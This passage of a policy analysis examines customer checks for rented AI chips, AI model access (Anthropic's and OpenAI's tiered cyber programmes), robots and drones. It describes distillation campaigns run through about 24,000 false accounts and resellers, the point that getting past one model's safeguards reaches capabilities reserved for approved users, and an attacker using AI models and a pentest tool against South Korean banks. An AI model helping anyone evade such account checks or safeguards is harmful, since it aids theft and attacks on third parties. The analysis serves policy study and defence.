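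The seller may also not want to look closely. A chip maker that has to vet a customer worth billions has a strong reason to accept the customer's explanations. An outside inspector who counts the chips in the customer's data centre doesn't have that incentive, because the inspector doesn't stand to lose a sale.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, roughly what an H100 uses, that is about a million chips, or 1,400 clusters at the rule's threshold. Newer chips use more power, so the number could be much smaller.

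Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap could have a legal explanation. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent first, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling, because the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so outsiders can't easily check the total, but the trade figures make large-scale smuggling hard to dismiss.

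If the estimate is even roughly right, displacement could greatly reduce what the rental rule achieves. A company refused chips in Malaysia can try to buy smuggled ones, use Chinese-made chips or rent in the United States. These substitutes may be worse, since smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and Chinese chips have been slower. Under the earlier formula, the rule could still prevent much of the harm even if most customers switch, provided the substitutes are much less useful.

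The rule also tries to directly block one substitute, which is for a company to have its own AI chips made abroad. Foundries and chip-packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced design falls outside the controls, which makes this harder.

### How suppliers have reacted

Suppliers have pulled back much further than the threshold requires. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited by Nanos and colleagues, reports that Nvidia has asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly refusing to deliver even servers that customers in the region had already ordered. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

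Banks have good reason to hesitate, because a data centre that borrowed against a five-year contract with a Chinese tenant may lose that income in February, and the lender can't know whether the government will grant a licence. The threat of refusal has therefore already affected customers, although officials have not had time to refuse many of them.

Instead of stopping shipments, a chip maker could set a quota, for example that at least 51% of a data centre's capacity must go to non-Chinese customers. This is simple to explain, but it is a poor way to limit computing power because the number of chips it allows depends on the data centre's size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the rule's threshold, while one with 1,000 could rent them 490, which is below the threshold. A large operator could also rent more chips to Chinese companies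 by adding other customers. Such a quota might make a data centre less dependent on China, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from training a large model there.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

Checking who owns a company and what it is computing can intrude on its privacy. The ownership check is fairly easy to defend, because hardly any private individual rents 760 H100s and the rule therefore mostly collects information about companies. The 2024 proposal would have affected many more people, because it covered foreign customers of any size, including somebody renting a small server for a personal website. Their identity documents could have leaked, as driving licences have.

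Enforcing the recommender exemption is harder, since the surest way to confirm what a customer is computing is to read its code or data. Few companies would want a data centre to do that, and a bank or hospital might break the law by allowing it. The data centre could first check less revealing signs, such as how heavily the chips exchange data, and ask for an explanation only when these don't match the customer's stated use. This would catch careless customers more often than skilled ones, who could disguise the pattern if they accepted somewhat slower computing.

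The paperwork costs little compared with a large rental, as the earlier example suggests, but it is harder for small foreign firms than for big American ones. A big American cloud firm has lawyers and already checks its customers, while a small Indonesian one has to trace ownership through several countries, interpret an American rule that American law firms find unclear, and wait for a licence before its chips arrive. Some of its customers may move to the American firm simply because that firm is exempt from the country licence. Quick decisions on small orders, or a list of customers officials have already approved, would reduce this disadvantage.

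Lost sales are much larger. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Supporters can fairly answer that the rule was meant to end some of these deals, such as contracts with Chinese AI developers. The total doesn't separate those from deals cancelled by mistake, as a contract with a Thai hospital would be, and a delayed deal may still go ahead once the customer has a licence.

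Lost business could also weaken the controls. The US government can make a data centre operator in Malaysia check its customers only because the operator wants American chips. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage US interests. If Southeast Asian operators decide that American chips are too legally risky and buy Chinese ones instead, they won't need US approval for their customers. This would be slow, because operators would have to replace expensive equipment and rewrite software, and Chinese factories would have to make enough chips for them as well as for customers at home. AIAIAI.FYI reports a more immediate possibility, that Chinese developers will train their models in China and rent abroad only to run them. They could then split the rented chips among many unlinked sites, because the machines answering one user's question don't need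 to be connected to those answering another's.

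## Customer checks for access to AI models

Most people who use an advanced AI model open an account with the company that runs it and never rent a chip. The company can check them at sign-up and for as long as they use the model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ask for identity documents only in some cases. They keep their slowest checks for customers who want a model to do work it normally refuses.

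### Tying an account to a person

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that customers may have to prove who they are when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. The customer photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. The whole process usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic accepts only the physical original, which should make it harder to pass with an edited picture of a licence, the method used by the man who rented out hundreds of false driver accounts.

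An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic keeps no copies but can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, suggests that OpenAI also uses Persona. Fewer companies hold copies of each document this way, but a leak at Persona could expose customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a customer may face either or both. For the business check, the customer gives the organisation's legal name and address, and sometimes a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official records.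 For the identity check, a person shows a government photo ID and, if asked, takes a selfie.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. At car2go, about 20 people opened some 80 accounts; a rule like this would have limited them to about 20 unless they had other people's documents. But OpenAI's published list of business documents includes nothing about who ultimately owns the company, so a shell company with genuine papers might pass.

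### Who may ask a model to break in

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Red teams, which are often in-house, do the same job. These testers' requests to a model can look exactly like a criminal's, because both want a program that exploits the same flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore ask for evidence about the customer and loosen the safeguards for customers they approve.

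Anthropic's scheme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
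| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| What the applicant shows | Identity or business details, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and what the middle tier blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

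Much of the evidence for the middle tier comes from someone other than the applicant. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or to public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers links to registries that it can check itself, and a screenshot usually isn't enough. Checking a registry is similar to asking the issuer whether a licence is genuine, which would have exposed the forged licences that GAO used to order radioactive material. But organisations "attest" to their own security, including background checks on staff and control of the devices they use, and a dishonest one could attest falsely.

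Anthropic continues to monitor customers after approving them. It normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and its staff review the warnings its software raises. An Anthropic approval letter from September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, limits the customer to the uses described in the application and lets Anthropic narrow or withdraw the approval if the customer does anything else. Anthropic forbids some activities, such as extortion, in every tier.

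If a company gives Red Team Access to more than 75 people, all its workspaces lose that access until the company is back within the limit. The cap limits how many people could lend or leak the access, but not how much work they do with it, because each person can run many agents.

Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission, usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service, which is in effect a hire with operator. The firm's staff operate the model, review the results and give the client only the finished work, so the client never sends the model a request. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers send requests under the looser safeguards.

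OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works, and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and, since 1 October 2026, a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in (OpenAI). Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch it on, so the normal safeguards still apply to an approved customer's ordinary work.

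The tiers matter most for the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests with Blue access, but GPT-6.2 Astra does so only with Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval even with Red.

### The same model as Fable and as Mythos

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users because it has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Individual researchers can also use Mythos through the lowest tier of the cybersecurity scheme.

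Software checks the requests users send to Fable, an Anthropic model. If it flags a request about cybersecurity, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). A customer whose harmless request is flagged therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. Because each false alarm does less harm, Anthropic can flag more requests than if it refused every flagged one. False alarms still matter to people who work in these fields all day, and Anthropic had to revise the biology safeguards on an earlier version, Fable 5, to reduce them.

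Equipment hire has similar classes, such as the licence categories for lorries and the PAL Card for lifting platforms. These show that someone can operate the machine safely, but not what they want it for. Anthropic asks about skill and purpose, and can withdraw its approval at any time, whereas a PAL Card lasts five years.

Vehicle hire differs in two important ways. First, a driver can't turn a van into a lorry, but Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the capabilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved customers. Second, a lorry hire company relies on a driving licence issued by someone else, while Anthropic and OpenAI set the criteria, assess applicants and sell the access themselves. An applicant who thinks a decision is unfair has no independent body to appeal to.

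Anthropic and OpenAI began with different ideas of how many people to approve. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, while OpenAI was already opening its tools to a wider group of verified users. Anthropic considered its model too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI wanted more defenders to have such tools. By October, individuals could apply to both schemes, and the two looked much alike.

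### Washington's part in releases

The US government has also influenced who can use these models. Techzine's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the government directed it to block access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

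An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. That argument seems fair, since the government made a company withdraw two products for 19 days.

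The chip rental rule has a published threshold whose meaning lawyers can argue about, but nobody outside the government can argue about the criteria for releasing a model in the same way. The administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information. Customers can't plan for release decisions either. A hospital that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight, whatever checks it had passed. The government also reviews every customer's application for Specialized Access together with Anthropic.

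### False accounts by the thousand

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese AI developers had got access anyway and used Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

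That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit low enough to slow the developers down much would also have inconvenienced many honest customers. Accounts are also cheap where a phone number is enough to open one. At the average US price in the Cambridge index, verification codes for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200. A rule of one account per passport would cost far more to get around.

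Much of this access came through resellers, which sell access to Claude and other models to customers the providers would turn away. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. A reseller is a straw renter operating on a large scale, and as with rented chips, the provider sees only the reseller's accounts and not its customers.

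Anthropic competes with these developers and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. But according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions too.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory describes resellers, as well as companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

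Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025. It also calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers described it to Reuters as one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is when a company uses its own models or has permission. These disagreements are mostly about how much distillation helped, and the false accounts are harder to explain away.

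Criminals can also steal access from a customer who has already passed the checks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that in August 2026 Anthropic began locking people out of their Claude accounts after malware hijacked their login sessions. To the customer, this resembles a wrongful suspension, but leaving the account open would let the thief keep using it in the customer's name.

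Stolen access is worth more when the account has looser safeguards, which helps explain why the trusted-access schemes require security keys and other login protections. Software often signs in with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, even for Defense Access. If a login lasts only an hour, a thief has much less time to use or sell it.

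### What repeated use gives away

A truck rental firm may see an attacker only once, for ten minutes, but a developer that wants to copy an AI model has to query it millions of times and risks making a revealing mistake each time.

Suppose each false account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a clear clue, such as a payment card that the provider has already linked to a banned customer. Someone with one account will almost certainly go undetected. A network of 20,000 accounts would leave about 20 clues on average, and if each account's chance were independent of the others, the chance of leaving none would be about two in a billion. The provider can use one clue to find many other accounts if they share a card, a network address or a timetable.

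Anthropic found the DeepSeek accounts in much this way. They shared payment methods, and their activity rose and fell together. The content of the requests also exposed the developers. A single request for careful data analysis might look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

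Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Catching misuse in progress is much better than learning about it after a crime, but MiniMax still kept the answers it had already collected.

A provider sees less if the accounts are spread over several companies. The US agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud firms and resellers compare what they see, and Anthropic says it already shares technical clues with other AI developers and with cloud firms. Rental firms need the same kind of arrangement to catch split orders, but AI companies can start by sharing patterns of use, without exchanging every customer's name.

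The agencies also suggest subtly worsening the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the stolen data is less useful. An honest researcher who runs the same test thousands of times could look like a copier. A suspended researcher can at least complain, but one who unknowingly receives worse answers may publish wrong results and see no reason to appeal.

These measures work best against misuse that requires heavy use of the model. A criminal who wants one working program may need only one account and an afternoon, which leaves the provider not much better off than the truck rental firm, except that it can read the requests.

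### The South Korean bank intrusions

Between late September and early October 2026, somebody hacked several South Korean financial firms and stole customer data. At least nine banks were targets, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000.

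The security company CrowdStrike gives its account of the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese engineer had published a few months earlier. ARTEX tests networks for weaknesses but has no model of its own, so users have to connect it to one. Its web page says people should not use it against live systems, but nobody can enforce this.

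Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but people can run other companies' models in it, so Anthropic's part is hard to judge. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model answered in the remaining sessions. CrowdStrike says the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions.

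An identity check could have acted at several points, with very different results:

| What the attacker used | How the attacker got it | What an identity check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Free download | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Probably through a reseller | Identified the reseller, unless the reseller checked its own customers |
| GLM and Grok | Not reported | Possibly refused or traced the attacker |
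| Claude, if a Claude model answered | Not reported | Possibly revealed a customer in China, where Anthropic does not sell access |

The attacker used DeepSeek and ARTEX for most of the work, and both would still have been available even if Anthropic and the company behind Grok had refused access. A customer check would probably have helped more with tracing the attacker than with stopping the attack. CrowdStrike got its best lead by luck, because the attacker had left files open to anyone on the internet. In one of them, the attacker had asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher from Maoming in southern China.

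CrowdStrike thinks the CV probably describes the attacker, but it may describe somebody else. A man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter, and the attacker's identity was still unconfirmed when The Korea Times published *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). A reseller that had checked the customer's face against a passport could have given the police a more reliable name and made it less likely that an innocent person would be called. But a reseller whose business is getting customers past the checks has a strong reason not to keep such records.

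Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that CrowdStrike also blames the banks, saying their weak security let the attacker in. If a cheap model was enough to find the weaknesses, restricting the best models would have done little to protect these banks. Fixing the weaknesses would have worked against any attacker, much as a barrier on a bridge works against any vehicle.

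### If a similar model is free to download

The bank case helps critics who think customer checks at AI companies are pointless. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, and people can download them without an account. These critics argue that people will be able to use a free model next year for whatever Anthropic refuses to do today, while honest customers have to hand over their passports in the meantime.

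This argument is convincing for crimes that an older model can already help with, such as writing phishing emails, which doesn't require Mythos. It is less convincing for attacks that only the newest models can manage, because defenders can repair flaws in the months before other models catch up. Suppose approved defenders with early access repair a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month. After three months 73% would be left, after six months 53%, and after a year 28%. If open-weight models catch up after six months, attackers who use them would find about half as many serious flaws to exploit.

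These figures are invented, and the real rate varies widely. A large bank may fix a flaw within days, while a small clinic may never fix it. The delay also helps only if defenders get the model first, so a scheme that approves them slowly loses part of the advantage it was meant to create.

Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much a few months can matter. On a test called CVE Rediscovery (CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws), Anthropic reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 78.3% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, so the older model failed about twice as often. But Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. An attacker limited to a model that good would lose an advantage but would still be far from helpless. In the earlier formula for harm prevented, the substitute would be nearly as harmful as the original on easy targets and much less harmful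 on hard ones.

Checks can also affect how far free models lag behind. The US agencies say that distillation has considerably shortened Chinese companies' development times, and some of these companies publish their models' weights. If the agencies are right, catching false accounts helps preserve that lag, though not for ever, since the companies also do their own research.

Critics have a better point when they say that refused customers may turn to open-weight models. Someone who asks Fable for help with an attack leaves a record and gets an answer from a weaker model, but if they run an open-weight model at home, no provider has a record. A check that turns away too many people could therefore make the remaining misuse harder to detect. This is an argument for limiting and monitoring customers instead of banning them, at least while there are only doubts about them.

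### Mistakes, appeals and unequal access

Customers get several attempts at Anthropic's identity check, and those who still fail can ask for help through a form. Blurred photographs are a common reason for failing. Customers whose accounts are banned can appeal to Anthropic's safety team, but they have to sign in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which may be difficult if a thief has taken over the account. Applicants rejected for the cyber scheme can reapply after seven days.

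OpenAI is stricter. It says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give details of the decision, though some customers may get another attempt or an appeal. The developer whose forum post is mentioned above submitted a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese while the account was in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. Another user, ryanlldridge, sent a screen capture instead of a photograph of the card and learned that one rejected attempt can make an organisation ineligible to try again.

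Two complaints are too few to establish how often this happens, especially since people whose check went smoothly rarely write about it. But a rule against repeated attempts penalizes honest mistakes as well as fraud. An honest developer who fails the check can't try again under another name, as a fraudster with several stolen identities can.

Customers can also lose access because of a provider's mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and took Daybreak Blue away from the individuals affected. It apologised and asked them to apply again, which meant proving their identity a second time, but did not promise to restore their access.

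Small and foreign researchers face other obstacles even when everything works. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum titled *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether Russian identity documents qualify, and the best answer another user could find in the official help was, in effect, to try it and see. A lone researcher can't get Red Team Access or, normally, Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work before Anthropic will consider it for the middle tier, so even an excellent firm could be excluded in its first year.

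Most of these rules have a sensible purpose. Requiring a year of registration stops applicants from using a new shell company, and organisations usually have more to lose than individuals do. But criminals who use stolen accounts or open-weight models don't apply to either scheme, and many people who find flaws in widely used software work alone or unpaid, so they may not qualify. A provider could let these researchers work under supervision, for example through an accredited firm that reviews their results, as Anthropic already allows for managed services.

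Large customers have had more success changing the rules. Businesses objected when Anthropic required them to let it store what they sent to its most advanced models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company announced a new system in response on 1 September 2026. Software will look for misuse in records that stay on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI had announced a similar system the month before, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic normally keeps other customers' data for 30 days, and longer if its software has flagged it (Anthropic).

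A lone developer has no such bargaining power, so appeals matter more to them. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many customers they suspend or reject, how many appeal, how long a decision takes and how many get their access back, with separate figures for individuals and each country. If one country's documents failed five times as often as another's, the companies would know to check the software for faults before blaming the customers.

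## Customer checks for rented robots and drones

A model provider can read a customer's requests but may not see what a rented robot does when the customer uses the answers to control it. The robot's owner knows who rented it but may not know which software is controlling it. These gaps matter little while rented robots come with a human operator, as most still do.

### What people can hire in China

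Chinese firms rent out robots mainly to dance and greet customers at shops and events. In early 2025, renting a humanoid robot cost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a day. Prices had fallen by more than 70% by October 2026, when 蔡 (2026) compared rental platforms for a Hangzhou newspaper in *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元 机器人租赁走向“量增价跌”*. The cleaning robot's price below comes from 华龙网's market survey, *调查与思考｜机器人租赁，价格战后拼什么* (2026), and the household robot's price comes from 廖's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026).

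| Machine | Price |
|---|---|
| Unitree U2, a humanoid that dances | About 3,000 yuan ($450) a day |
| Unitree G1, a more basic humanoid | About 2,000 yuan ($300) a day |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog | 164 yuan ($24) a day |
| Cleaning robot | 139 yuan ($21) a day |
| Household robot | 3,000 yuan ($450) a month |

The deposit for an ordinary humanoid robot is usually several thousand yuan, but for some expensive models it roughly equals the machine's value, according to *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026), an article in China's Legal Daily (法治日报).

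Manila Bulletin's *short term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs* (2026) reports that firms typically send one engineer with each robot. One Hangzhou firm charges 300 yuan a day for an operator, as much as it charges for a robot dog. The same fee would add only 15% to the rental price of a G1 humanoid, so supervision is much easier to afford in robot rental than in van hire. The robots also often need an operator. Ai Lin, who hires out a humanoid in Hangzhou, says in *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) that today's robots can't operate on their own and are "basically oversized toys".

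Some customers hire a robot without an operator. In October 2025, a customer in Hunan returned one with a stiff arm joint. The owner kept part of the deposit, and the customer sued. The owner then gave the money back because he had too little evidence of the robot's condition at handover. An owner with so little evidence would also struggle to show what a customer did with the robot.

The firm that takes the booking may not be the one that delivers the robot. For example, middlemen may pass a Beijing customer's order to a supplier in Guangdong. As with resold computing power, each firm can assume that another has checked the customer.

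No Chinese or US rule appears to require a robot rental firm to judge whether a customer is dangerous. Firms do ask for personal details, but mostly to get their property back. *“免押租赁”遭遇信息“过度索取” 如何保护消费者隐私安全？* (冀, 2026) describes excessive requests by Chinese shops that rent out cameras and phones without a deposit. One woman wanted a camera for four days, at about 220 yuan. The shop asked for her credit score, a ticket or hotel booking, her pay or social insurance records, two months of attendance records and a screen recording of her work chats. She cancelled. A lawyer told the reporter that the work chats had nothing to do with renting a camera. They would also be almost useless for judging whether someone renting a robot meant to hurt anyone.

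A driverless taxi is a hire with operator, where the operator is the company's own software. The passenger chooses a destination but never controls the car, and the company can refuse the destination or end the trip. Someone who rents an ordinary car with driver-assistance software still has to show a licence and supervise the driving.

### Rules that identify the robot

China's new rules are mostly about the machines. A standard published in 2026 gives every humanoid a 29-character identity code that nobody may change, and requires companies to record all humanoids sold or used in China. More than 28,000 robots had codes by June, according to *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026). Like a vehicle identification number, the code can be traced to the robot's owner, but the owner's rental records would have to show who had the robot on a given day.

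In ethics guidelines issued on 30 November, China's science ministry tells developers to build in ways for people to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). Under a draft ethics standard, humanoids would also have tamper-proof IDs (Stan, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, 2026). From 29 December, China will require export licences for certain legged robots, parts and software (TechNode, *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology*, 2026). The licensing rule affects what foreign rental firms can buy but doesn't require them to check their customers.

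### Who the drone rules bind

Rules for drones are more developed, and in the United States they place separate duties on the maker, the owner and the pilot:

| US rule | Who must comply | What it means for a hired drone |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot certificate for work flights | The person flying, or a certified pilot who supervises and can take over at once | The renter needs a certificate or a certified companion |
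| Free online safety test for recreational flights | The person flying | The renter can take it on the day of the hire |
| Registration | The owner | The government has the hire firm's details, not the renter's |
| Remote identification | The maker, who builds it in, and the person flying, who must keep it working | A signal leads to the drone's owner and the pilot's position |

To get the certificate, a pilot must pass a written test, and the Transportation Security Administration vets the applicant, much as it vets foreign flight students. The certificate has no photograph, so a clerk has to compare the name with another document. The clerk can also look the pilot up in a public Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) database. None of these rules specifically requires a hire firm to make these checks, although a firm that gives a drone to an obviously unfit customer risks a claim for negligent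 entrustment. A renter can also avoid the certificate requirement by saying the flight is for fun, which a clerk can't easily check.

Remote identification, which the FAA has enforced since March 2024, works like a number plate that broadcasts by radio. The drone sends out an identifying number, its position and, on most new models, the position of the controller. Police nearby can receive the signal, and the FAA can match the number to the registered owner. If the drone is hired, the owner is the rental firm, which can then look up the customer.

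A drone's signal can lead police to the person holding the controller, even if a straw renter signed the contract. In the Oklahoma City case, the truck's identification number led only to the rental shop. However, someone must be close enough to receive the drone's signal during the flight, and GAO found in 2024 that many police agencies knew little about these signals.

The rules also exempt recreational drones that weigh less than 250 grams from registration and remote identification. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, sells camera drones that weigh 249 grams. A light drone does less damage if it falls on somebody, but its camera can invade people's privacy just as much as a heavier drone's.

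### DJI removes its no-fly zones

For more than a decade, DJI's software also stopped its drones from taking off in or entering certain areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an exemption. DJI added central Washington to these areas after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. The restrictions protected hire firms too, because they applied to any customer, including one who didn't know about restricted airspace.

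On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these limits in the United States with warnings based on FAA maps. Pilots can now dismiss a warning and keep flying. DJI said that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, that remote identification gives the authorities a way to enforce the rules, and that the FAA had never required built-in limits. It also said the old system had delayed legitimate work, including emergency services' flights, and that a similar change in Europe the year before had produced no evidence of greater risk.

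The reasons are partly convincing. The old zones didn't match the legal ones exactly, so they could block lawful flights and allow unlawful ones. They also didn't stop every accident. Four days before the change, a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put a hole in its wing. But the old limits could prevent an illegal flight, whereas remote identification helps to find the pilot afterwards. Brendan Schulman, who once ran DJI's policy work, warned that the change could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Many people who hire a drone for a holiday know little about them.

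The FAA counted 411 illegal drone flights near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than a year earlier. DJI's decision may have contributed, but the count doesn't separate DJI's drones from others. The increase also followed weeks of publicity about mysterious lights over New Jersey, which probably made people report more drones. Comparing illegal flights by DJI's drones with those by other makers' drones, before and after January 2025, would provide better evidence.

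A determined attacker could already get around the limits by modifying the software or using another company's drone, so removing them probably affected careless pilots more. Hire firms can still set their own boundaries on some drones made for businesses. With other drones, they now depend on customers to heed the warnings.

### When a general AI model runs the robot

A customer who rents a robot without an operator normally needs some skill to make it do anything new. General AI models are starting to remove that need. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, to a cheap robot arm and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in paint. The results were very good after five tries.

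Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid that rents for about 2,000 yuan a day. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

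Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 31 of the other 70 attempts, or 44%. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Walking a robot with a camera to a chosen place is enough for some kinds of misuse, such as spying on a neighbour.

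Results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

A renter doesn't have to be in the same room as the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet. It also notes that the models are slow, which leaves long gaps between commands. A robot that waits several seconds for each command can fold a shirt, but the model may react too late if a child runs in front of the robot.

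### Who can see misuse and stop it

With a hired van, the owner has most of the control that the driver lacks. When a renter connects a robot to an AI model, at least three companies may each have part of it:

| Company | What it can see | How it can intervene | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's owner | The renter's name and perhaps the robot's location | Send an operator, or shut the robot down if it has that feature | Which model is directing the robot, and what the renter asked for |
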